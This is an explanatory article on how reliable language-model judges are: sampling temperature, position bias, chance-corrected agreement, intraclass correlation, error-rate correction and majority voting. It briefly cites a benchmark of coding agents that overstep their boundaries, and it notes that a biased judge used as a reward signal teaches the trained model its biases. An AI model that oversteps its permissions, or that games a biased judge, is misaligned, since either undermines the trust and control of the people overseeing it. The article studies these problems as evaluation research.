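# How reliable language models are as automated judges, and how reasoning settings and prompt wording affect them

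## What is a language-model judge, and what would make one reliable?

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates one or more texts, usually written by another language model. It might pick the better of two answers or grade a single answer. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). They use it because much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer but not a travel blog post about Hawaii, and human judges are slow and expensive.

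Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of language-model judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 open-ended questions (MT-Bench), ran a website where visitors voted between two anonymous chatbots (Chatbot Arena), and compared language models' verdicts with people's. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human labellers 85% of the time, and the labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time.

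Judges are still commonly used for this kind of benchmarking. Companies also use them to evaluate their own products. For example, the search and recommendation system described in *Dear Algo* (2026) uses a production judge to score the relevance of its results. Judges can also be used in training. Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually build a reward model first. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a reward model starts as a copy of the language model and learns from labelled comparisons to give each answer a number r, so that the chance of answer 1 beating answer 2 is exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)). An optimiser then trains the chatbot to produce answers with a higher r. A judge can replace the reward model as the source of this training signal, and it can also pick the best of several candidate answers after training. *JudgeBench* (Tan,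 Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes both uses.

The harm a bad judge does differs between these uses. Random errors in a benchmark make a ranking less precise, but adding more questions will correct this. A consistent preference for long answers is much worse in training, because the model being trained will learn to write long answers.

### One item from prompt to verdict

In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the judge compares two answers to a question about norms of business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The prompt begins by instructing the judge to act impartially and choose the assistant that better answers the user's question. It then gives the rubric, meaning the criteria for the verdict. Here the rubric is a single sentence listing helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, though one for grading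 exam solutions might include a page of rules for partial credit. After the rubric are warnings against favouring an answer for its position, its length or the assistant's name. The prompt ends with the question and the two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B".

The judge then generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

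p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the software draws the next token from the model's own probabilities. A lower T shifts probability toward the more likely tokens, and at T = 0 the software picks the most likely one.

Suppose that, at the point of naming a winner, the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. If we run the same prompt many times at temperature T = 1, about 60% of the runs will favour A. At T = 0.5 the share rises to 69%, and at T = 0 it is, at least in principle, 100%. Lowering the temperature makes the verdicts more consistent without changing the model's underlying 60–40 split, so it hides how close the call was.

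Many recent models don't let users adjust the temperature, so the common advice to run judges at temperature zero can't be followed on them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which covers the preceding model, allows only 1.0 or no value. OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling parameters such as temperature either, according to the OpenAI developer forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, which lists GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off as an exception.

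A judge usually generates other text before it names a winner. The prompt used by Zheng and colleagues requires a short explanation first, and since each token depends on the ones before it, a chance word early in the explanation can change the verdict. Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, which is separate text produced before the answer that the provider may show, summarise or hide. A reasoning setting controls the length of the trace. The trace and the answer share one output limit, and Anthropic warns that when this limit is small, Claude Fable 5.2 can stop after the trace and before any visible text, in which case there is no verdict.

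If the judge's output contains a verdict, a program still has to find it. Under the 2023 prompt, the judge must give the letter A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets, and the program searches the output for that pattern. When the pattern is missing, someone has to decide whether to rerun the item, drop it or count it as an error.

Evaluators also often send each pair of answers to the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and then have to reconcile the two verdicts. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only when the same answer won both times, and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. Tan and colleagues also swapped the order, but counted contradictory verdicts as a mistake by the judge. The same outputs can therefore produce different results depending on the scoring rule, which is not part of the judge's prompt.

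A judging set-up includes more than the model. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, tests the model and the rubric as a unit. *Dear Algo* lists the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding (how the software picks tokens) and the threshold that turns a score into a decision. It argues that a validation covers this combination as a whole, so a team that validates a judge and then swaps in a newer model has an unvalidated judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes one judging call as a random mapping from (q, r_A, r_B, p, θ) to a verdict, where q is the question, r_A and r_B are the answers, p is the prompt template and θ stands for the settings, including the choice of model and the order of the answers. Because the mapping is random, a single verdict is one draw from a distribution, and most evaluations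 draw only once.

### Comparing answers and grading them

The etiquette item calls for a pairwise verdict, in which the judge chooses between two answers. A judge can instead give a pointwise score, which is a grade or label for a single answer. Zheng and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10 for these scores.

Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Comparing 6 chatbots on a question takes 15 pairs, and comparing 100 takes 4,950. Pointwise scoring needs only one call per answer, but it can miss a small difference that a side-by-side comparison would reveal, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. The better choice often depends on the purpose. Pairwise verdicts suit collecting preferences, but knowing only that one student's proof is better than another's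 is of little use to a teacher. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which concerns the grading of human mathematics solutions, identifies rubric-based grading and feedback to students as cases that need an absolute score.

Scores can be turned into comparisons afterwards by counting the answer with the higher score as the winner, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does. The same judge might not choose that answer if it looked at both together.

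Either kind of judging can include a reference answer, a solution placed in the prompt for comparison. One of the 2023 examples shows why this helps. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. GPT-4 got $280 when asked to solve the problem. When asked to judge two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it calculated the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but the second answer misled it into adding them up to $295 and declaring that answer correct. To prevent such errors, Zheng and colleagues had the judge solve the problem separately, then pasted its solution into the judging prompt as the reference. This works for problems with a definite solution. For open-ended writing, a suitable reference may not exist, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* leaves one of its datasets out of the reference-based tests for that reason.

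### Four meanings of "unreliable"

People who call a judge unreliable may have quite different complaints in mind. Yagubyan separates four, and the etiquette item can illustrate them all.

- The judge disagrees with itself. Someone sends the identical prompt again and the other answer wins.
- The judge leans. GPT-4 preferred the GPT-3.5 answer when it came first and the Vicuna answer when that came first, and both times it gave greater detail as a reason. If this happens across many items, it is position bias, a tendency to prefer the answer in a particular place whatever its content. A judge can lean towards length or towards its own writing in the same way.
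- The verdict depends on wording or settings. Someone rephrases the instruction without changing what it asks, or alters the temperature, and gets a different winner.
- Judges disagree with each other. A second model receives the same prompt and picks the other answer.

These problems have different remedies. Rerunning the judge and taking a majority vote addresses the first problem but not the second, because a judge that favours the first answer will still favour it in the majority vote. Swapping the order of the answers reveals position bias but not length bias. A team that always uses one prompt and one model won't see the last two problems, even though they may affect its results.

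A judge's consistency also depends on the items it compares. Almost any judge will give unstable verdicts when two answers are nearly equal in quality, and will look steady when they are very unequal. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) therefore treats items, judges and changes to the prompt as separate sources of variation, and estimates how far to trust the decision on each item.

### Reliability and validity

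None of the four complaints is about validity, which is whether verdicts track the quality they are supposed to measure. Usage varies, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts validity as one component of reliability, but there is a good reason to separate them.

A judge can be perfectly repeatable without measuring anything. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the example of a judge that always picks the first answer, and so returns the same verdict on every rerun. Swapping the answers would expose this judge, but a pointwise judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 would pass every test in the previous section, even though its scores carry no information about the answers. It sees one answer at a time, so it can't have an order bias, and it gives no answer a higher score than another. Its scores stay the same when the prompt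 is reworded, and it agrees completely with any other judge of the same design.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that always gives the same answer to a thermometer welded to one reading. They propose a test that keeps the criterion fixed, such as whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, and edits the claim. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, as reordering the clauses does, and change it when the correct verdict changes. For example, replacing "this basin" with "all basins" in "The method may improve performance in this basin" may make the claim go beyond its evidence. Let S be the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. A judge that always answers 7 has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that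 changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would give both of these useless judges a score of one half, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting the two numbers separately. They also prove that every combination of S and R is possible, so a high S puts no lower limit on R.

Norman and colleagues call repeatability necessary but not sufficient for validity. That seems right for a single verdict, since a coin toss can't track anything, but a noisy judge may be more useful than its self-agreement suggests. Suppose one judge has a 70% chance of being right on every item, independently on each run. Two of its runs agree only 58% of the time, yet a majority of three runs is right 78% of the time, and more runs would raise that further. Suppose another judge is always right on 70% of items and always wrong on the rest. Someone who measured only repeatability would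 choose this second judge because it agrees with itself perfectly, even though rerunning it would never improve its accuracy.

Telling these two apart requires labels from outside the judge, and most of them come from three datasets. MT-Bench records the preferences of 58 people, mostly graduate students, who chose between chatbots' answers to its 80 questions. JudgeBench tests for objective correctness with 350 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other has subtle errors. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench to test reward models. It covers chat, safety and reasoning, and each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer that people have verified. A typical pair consists of working code and code with a bug.

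These standards for a good verdict can conflict. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench partly because, on hard questions, people may prefer the longer or more plausible answer to the correct one. A judge could then match human preferences by repeating human mistakes.

Labels can also fail for mundane reasons. Norman and colleagues found that the standard software for loading RewardBench into this kind of test puts every chosen answer first, so a judge that always picks the first answer would get a perfect score. They had to randomise the order before using the benchmark.

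## How is a judge's reliability measured?

### Repeating the same prompt

The most direct test sends one prompt to a judge many times and counts the verdicts. Yagubyan defines an item's flip rate as

FR = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

where N is the number of runs and the three counts are the verdicts for answer A, for answer B and for a tie. In an invented example, ten runs give seven verdicts for A, two for B and one tie, so the flip rate is 0.3.

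Self-agreement is the chance that two runs give the same verdict. Ten runs form 45 pairs. In this example, 21 pairs match on A and one matches on B, so self-agreement is 22/45, or 49%. If all three minority verdicts had been B, the flip rate would still be 0.3, but self-agreement would be 53%. Papers use "consistency" for both measures, so one paper could report these ten runs as 70% consistent and another as 49%.

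The flip rate comes out too low when there are few runs. Suppose a judge would choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time over many runs. Three runs will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the average flip rate over many sets of three runs will be 21% instead of 30%. Counting matching pairs of runs avoids this bias. The mean over items can also be misleading. In Yagubyan's tests, GPT-4o-mini had a mean flip rate of 13.3% but a median of 4.0%, because a minority of items accounted for most of the flips.

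### Swapping the answers

Evaluators can calculate two further measures by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. The position flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. Norman and colleagues define position bias as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the answer shown first.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders and never declares a tie. It picks the same answer both times on 80 pairs and changes its verdict on the other 20, so the position flip rate is 0.2. If it picked the first-placed answer both times on all 20, first place won 120 of the 200 verdicts and the position bias is 0.1. If it picked the first-placed answer both times on 10 of those pairs and the second-placed answer both times on the other 10, the flip rate is still 0.2 but the position bias is zero, because position bias measures only the net preference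 for one position.

Without ties, then, position bias is at most half the position flip rate, which is a useful check on published figures. Norman and colleagues report that Qwen 3 8B has a position bias of 0.192 on MT-Bench and a position flip rate of 0.189. These numbers can't both describe the same tie-free verdicts, but they come from separate sets of runs, and one of them may include ties.

The position flip rate also includes flips caused by ordinary randomness. If a judge has no position preference but picks one answer 70% of the time and the other 30% on every item, its verdict will change on 42% of pairs when the order is swapped, the same rate as when the identical prompt is run twice. Only the excess over the rerun rate is evidence that order matters.

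A judge's preference for one model's writing can also look like position bias. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers across runs and reports that, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, response A won the majority vote on 72% of questions. Yagubyan treats this as position bias but acknowledges that some of the effect could be the judge preferring its own writing, because GPT-4o-mini had written every response A and GPT-4o every response B.

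### Correcting agreement for chance

To validate a judge, researchers usually compare its labels with a person's. Raw agreement, the share of items on which the two match, can be high by chance. For example, if the judge and the person each passed 90 of 100 answers chosen at random, they would still agree on about 82 of them on average.

| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 83 | 7 |
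| Judge fails | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 86 answers. However, two raters who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had passed 50 of the 100 answers and they had still agreed on 86, p_e would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.72.

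Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and it is common when what a judge looks for is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compared judges' labels with human ones. Gemini 3 Flash's kappa was 0.85 on one type of violation and slightly below zero on others that had hardly any cases. For example, if a judge and a human each flag two answers out of 100 but choose different ones, they agree on 96% of answers and kappa is −0.02.

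One response is to use a different coefficient. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and instead reports raw agreement, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) and Gwet's AC1. For two labels, PABAK always sets chance agreement at one half. AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as one label becomes dominant. For the table above, kappa is 0.22, PABAK is 0.72 and AC1 is 0.83.

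The three coefficients differ this much because chance agreement is never observed. Each coefficient estimates it from a model of how raters would have labelled the items if they had no real basis for agreeing, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains. That paper cites simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa in small, skewed samples, but it also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing one with the other changes the quantity being estimated. In the example, kappa seems more informative than AC1, because the judge caught only three of the ten answers that the human failed, and an AC1 of 0.83 would not reveal that. The better objection to kappa here is that it depends on very few failures. If the judge had caught one more of them and raised one fewer false alarm, kappa would have been 0.33. A sensible minimum is to publish the raw agreement next to the corrected figure, as *LLM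 Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, though publishing the full table of counts is better.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters or runs:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike plain kappa, alpha can weight disagreements by size, so that 2 against 8 counts for more than 7 against 8. With two raters and unordered labels, alpha is close to kappa (0.23 in the example). Alpha calculates chance from both raters' pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies. Alpha is just as sensitive to rare labels as kappa.

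### The "kappa deflation" claim

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement badly overstates how good judges are. On MT-Bench, agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge they tested. They call this gap kappa deflation, and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. They explain the gap by MT-Bench's three balanced labels (A, B and tie), which put chance agreement at about one third. But those numbers give a very different kappa:

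(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775

Human ties probably account for much of the difference. Norman and colleagues calculate agreement only on items where the human chose a winner, but apparently calculate kappa on all items. The original MT-Bench results support this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and humans agreed 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly the kappa that Norman and colleagues report alongside 85% agreement.

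RewardBench offers another check because it has no ties. When its answers are in random order, the correct answer should be in each position about half the time, so kappa should be close to 2 × agreement − 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agreement of 0.956 gives an expected kappa of 0.912, and Norman and colleagues report 0.898.

When both figures come from the same items, the gap between them is

p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

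With 85% agreement and chance agreement of one-third, the gap is 7.5 points. The gap adds no new information, because the formula derives it from the error rate and chance agreement. Norman and colleagues are also wrong that balanced labels raise chance agreement. With two labels, chance agreement is 0.5 for a 50–50 split and 0.82 for a 90–10 split.

Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure is still sound, provided that it covers the same items as the raw one.

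### Measuring repeated scores

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_runs + σ²_noise)

The σ²_runs term covers differences between runs, where one run gives higher scores overall than another, and σ²_noise covers everything else. Suppose the items' variance is 4, the noise variance is 1 and no run scores higher overall than another. The ICC of a single score is then 4/5, or 0.8. Averaging five scores divides the noise variance by five and raises the ICC to about 0.95.

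*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports higher reliability when repeated scores are averaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the average of five. With only 20 solutions, the 95% interval for the single-score ICC was wide, from 0.59 to 0.87.

This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses it rather than a rank correlation to compare judges with people. This is a sound choice because if a judge always gives one point less than a human, the rank correlation is still perfect but the ICC falls.

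The main weakness of the ICC is that it depends on the items being scored. If the judge in the invented example scored a set of very similar answers with a variance of 0.25, its ICC would drop from 0.8 to 0.2 with no change in its noise. This caveat applies to Yagubyan's ICCs of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, because Yagubyan deliberately used closely matched answers that averaged over 9 out of 10. Noise measured in points is easier to apply to other items. Yagubyan puts its standard deviation at about 0.6, which gives a single score a margin of ±1.2 points. The margin for the difference between two single scores would be about ±1.7, so an 8 and a 9 from one run each don't show which answer the judge rates higher.

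A high ICC across reruns is also weak evidence that a judge agrees with other raters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same material three times at temperature 0 and gave 94% of items the same score every time, for an ICC of 0.977. But Krippendorff's alpha between the study's two judges was 0.627, just under the conventional minimum of 0.667.

### Error rates and the true share of bad answers

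Often the aim is to estimate how many of a system's answers are bad. This calls for two error rates, which have to come from a sample with trusted labels. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad answers (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of good ones (its specificity). If 10% of a system's answers are truly bad, the judge flags

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.27

A report based on the judge's raw output would say that 27% of the answers are bad. Most of those flags are false alarms, because there are nine times as many good answers to be wrong about. The two rates are enough to undo the distortion:

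true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 0.10

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the two rates. If the judge assesses 1,000 answers, and its rates come from 100 labelled good answers and 100 labelled bad ones, the paper's variance formula gives the 10% estimate a margin of plus or minus about 11 points. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because most of the system's answers are good. Labelling 180 good answers and 20 bad ones instead would narrow the margin to about 9 points, and the paper provides a procedure for choosing the split.

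The denominator in the correction, 0.7, is Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It is also the factor by which a judge shrinks real differences between systems, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. If a second system gives bad answers 20% of the time, our judge will flag 34% of its answers, so a true gap of 10 points between the systems appears as 7. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives the same information on a more familiar scale. It equals (J + 1)/2, which is 0.85 for our judge. Neither measure depends on how many bad answers the labelled sample contains. Kappa does, but it equals J when the judge and the human flag the same number of answers, as in the earlier table, where both are 0.22.

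Collot and colleagues choose between judges using Youden's J, which is the share of violations caught plus the share of harmless answers cleared, minus one. In one case, 83 of 1,000 answers contained safety violations. Judge A caught 76% of them and cleared 85% of the harmless answers, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B had the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most of the answers were harmless, but A had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. In their simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy, which orders judges the same way as J, found the best judge for ranking systems 75% of the time, against 68% for accuracy.

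However, J does not account for sampling noise. Another of their cases compares a judge with 25% sensitivity and 97.5% specificity to one with 20% and 100%. The first has a slightly higher J (0.225 versus 0.20). But the second raises no false alarms, and if 20% of answers are violations and the error rates are known, its corrected estimates have a standard error about 14% smaller. J also weights the two error rates equally, which is wrong for a safety filter if a missed violation does far more harm than a false alarm.

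The correction has a more serious weakness when people compare systems. Because labels are expensive, people may measure a judge's error rates on one system's answers and reuse them for another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may differ between systems. Suppose a second system's bad answers are more polished and our judge catches only 60% of them. If 15% of the second system's answers are bad, the judge flags 26% of all its answers, and correcting this with the first system's error rates gives 8.6%. The second system then looks better than the first, whose true figure is 10%, even though it is worse.

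A real judge's J can differ between the systems it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B mark answers to biology questions and found a J of 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In the biology comparisons, using shared error rates for the two systems could give a confident estimate with the wrong sign. The resulting bias grows in proportion to 1/J, so it is largest for weak judges. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing error rates, which removes much of the saving in labels.

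### What item response theory adds

A 6 under a strict prompt and an 8 under a lenient one may express the same opinion of an answer. Kappa and the ICC work on the scores themselves and don't model where the difference comes from. Item response theory, which exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, does. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fit the following model to judges' scores:

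P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p (θ_j − β_pk)))

Here θ_j is the underlying quality of answer j, and p is the version of the prompt. The threshold β_pk is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring at least k, so strict prompts have high thresholds. The discrimination α_p (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) sets how sharply that chance rises with quality near the threshold. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, an answer of quality 1.5 has an 88% chance of scoring at least 4 when α_p is 2, but only a 62% chance when α_p is 0.5. With separate parameters, researchers can distinguish a strict prompt from one that separates good and bad answers poorly.

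Choi and colleagues gave seven judges four versions of each prompt and calculated one score for wording sensitivity and another called marginal reliability. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. They regard values above 0.7 as acceptable and say that a model with low marginal reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

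A higher marginal reliability doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is more capable. When the judges rated the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of conversations on a three-point scale, their marginal reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87. The same models scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on a five-point scale, because ratings on a finer scale carry more information about each conversation.

The model also estimates quality from the judge's own scores. Its estimate, θ, is whatever those scores have in common across prompt versions, so if a judge rewards length under every wording, length becomes part of θ. Choi and colleagues compare θ with estimates from human scores, but one of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, compares only the overall distributions. A judge could give the right spread of scores to the wrong answers and still have a distance of zero. The item-by-item correlations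 they also report are more informative, and these are 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to zero for images.

### Three misleading statistics from classical test theory

Classical test theory, an older framework behind exam statistics, treats each score as a true score plus error. Some of its statistics need only one set of verdicts and no trusted labels, so they are attractive for checking judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tests three of them by calculating each one twice, first on a judge's verdicts and then on error-free labels. If the two values are about the same, the statistic can't be measuring the judge's accuracy.

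Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist, so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the points.

KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, measures whether the points on a checklist tend to be met or missed together. It was 0.522 for the judge's labels and 0.523 for the error-free labels. The two were this close partly because the judge's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised the coefficient. KR-20 also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.7%, changing only that variation moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu objects to Choi and colleagues' 0.7 threshold because marginal reliability also rises with the spread of the answers.

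The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from a chosen pass mark. It ranges from 0 to 1, but it is not the probability that a pass or fail decision is correct. With a pass mark of five points, the judge made the right decision on 92.8% of answers, yet its index was 0.60. The error-free labels, which are right every time, had a lower index, 0.54.

Livingston–Lewis accuracy is closer to a probability. It treats the ten points as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often a decision based on them would match one based on the whole pool. This suits an exam board that writes new questions every year, but someone auditing a judge wants to know whether it applied these ten points correctly. Livingston–Lewis accuracy doesn't measure that, and at the same pass mark it was higher for the judge (0.81) than for the error-free labels (0.78).

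Zhu used one judge, and the usable answers covered only 13 questions, so the exact values may differ for other judges and questions. The objection doesn't depend on the exact values, because a statistic that gives a perfect scorer 0.54 can't be an estimate of accuracy.

The judge's error rates were far more useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 was too lenient: it credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed only 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which lines to rewrite. These figures exclude the 30 answers without usable verdicts. If each of those counts as a wrong decision, accuracy at the five-point pass mark falls from 92.8% to 79.5%.

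## Why does the same judge give different verdicts on the same item?

The simplest cause is sampling, since at any temperature above zero the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but verdicts can still vary because the probabilities shift slightly with the load on the server. Companies that host the same model may also run it differently, and a provider may change the model it serves under a given name without telling users.

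### Sampling

Yagubyan sent each of 29 items to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times at their default temperature of 1. The prompt asked for a label (A, B or tie) and no explanation. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across the two judges. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight items, but GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 11 items, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14.

The category of the question explained about 31% of the variation in flip rates. The choice of judge explained almost none, because the two judges were about equally unstable on average, but their flip rates differed by category. On coding questions the flip rate was 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini, while on reasoning questions it was 11% and 32%, respectively. Only two items were among the eight least stable for both judges, about the overlap expected by chance. On this evidence, one judge's flip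 rates are a poor guide to which items will be unstable for another.

The 13.6% flip rate measures how often a run differs from the most common verdict for an item, not how often two runs differ from each other. The published figures for each item imply that two runs differ at least 18% of the time on average, so more evaluations would change on a rerun than the roughly one in seven that Yagubyan reports.

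Yagubyan also says that a 100-question benchmark would contain 13.6 "incorrect outcomes" per run, but the study had no human labels to show which verdicts were incorrect. Flips in opposite directions also partly cancel out in a total. If we ignore ties, one system's wins on 100 such items would vary between reruns with a standard deviation of about 3. A system that usually wins 55–45 would tie or lose in roughly one rerun in 15. This variation matters for close rankings, but it is much smaller than an error of 13.6 questions.

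The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question. A judge choosing at random between the two answers and a tie would have a flip rate of about 67%. Yagubyan calls the 56% rate worse than a fair 50–50 split, which would be true if the judge had only two options. The most common verdict on this item was a tie, in 22 of the 50 runs, which is a reasonable verdict on two closely matched answers.

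The 13.6% average probably overstates how much sampling alone would change verdicts in ordinary use. Yagubyan used closely matched answers and randomised their order on every run, so the figure includes position bias as well as sampling noise. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%, even if its output never varied for a given order.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges (models whose parameters anyone can download) three times each, using the same prompt every time and a temperature of 0.6. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha.

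| Judge | Alpha, factual consistency of summaries | Alpha, MT-Bench comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Qwen) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items. When three runs don't all agree, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so on average two Qwen3 runs differed on at least 26% of items. This is higher than the 18% calculated from Yagubyan's data, even though the temperature was lower and the order was fixed.

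Self-agreement also depended on the criterion. When the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low alphas on fluency. The statistic itself may explain some of the low fluency results, since alpha can be low when nearly all the summaries deserve the same score.

### Evidence on newer models

The judges in these two studies are now old, but a more recent result is encouraging. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots handle everyday social situations, used its language-model judge to score recorded runs by GPT-6 Astra a second time, and all 273 outcomes stayed the same. If changes are independent between episodes, the true rate of change is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

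That is far steadier than the earlier judges, but the task was also different. The judge in *LUDIUS* applied a written rubric, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of rubric items. Verdicts have much more room to vary when a judge chooses between two good answers. The result can't show how much of the improvement came from a better judge and how much from clearer questions.

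*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models could answer easy questions correctly every time, but did not test them as judges. Its 544 questions are grouped into families, with an original and three close variants in each. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistent score, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

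We would expect a drop of about this size if errors were scattered at random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If it always failed on the same few families and never on others, its consistent score would have stayed near 97%. The remaining errors therefore seem to be mostly intermittent.

These scores are a poor estimate of how often a current judge changes its verdict. The consistent score combines reruns with changes to the question, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which most text judges never need.

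### Majority votes

The usual remedy for sampling noise is to run the judge several times and take the most common verdict. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each run independently gives the judge's usual one with probability p. The chance that a majority of three runs gives the usual verdict is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 86%, this comes to about 95%. But if p is 60%, three runs give only 65% and eleven runs about 75%. Reaching 95% would take around 65 runs.

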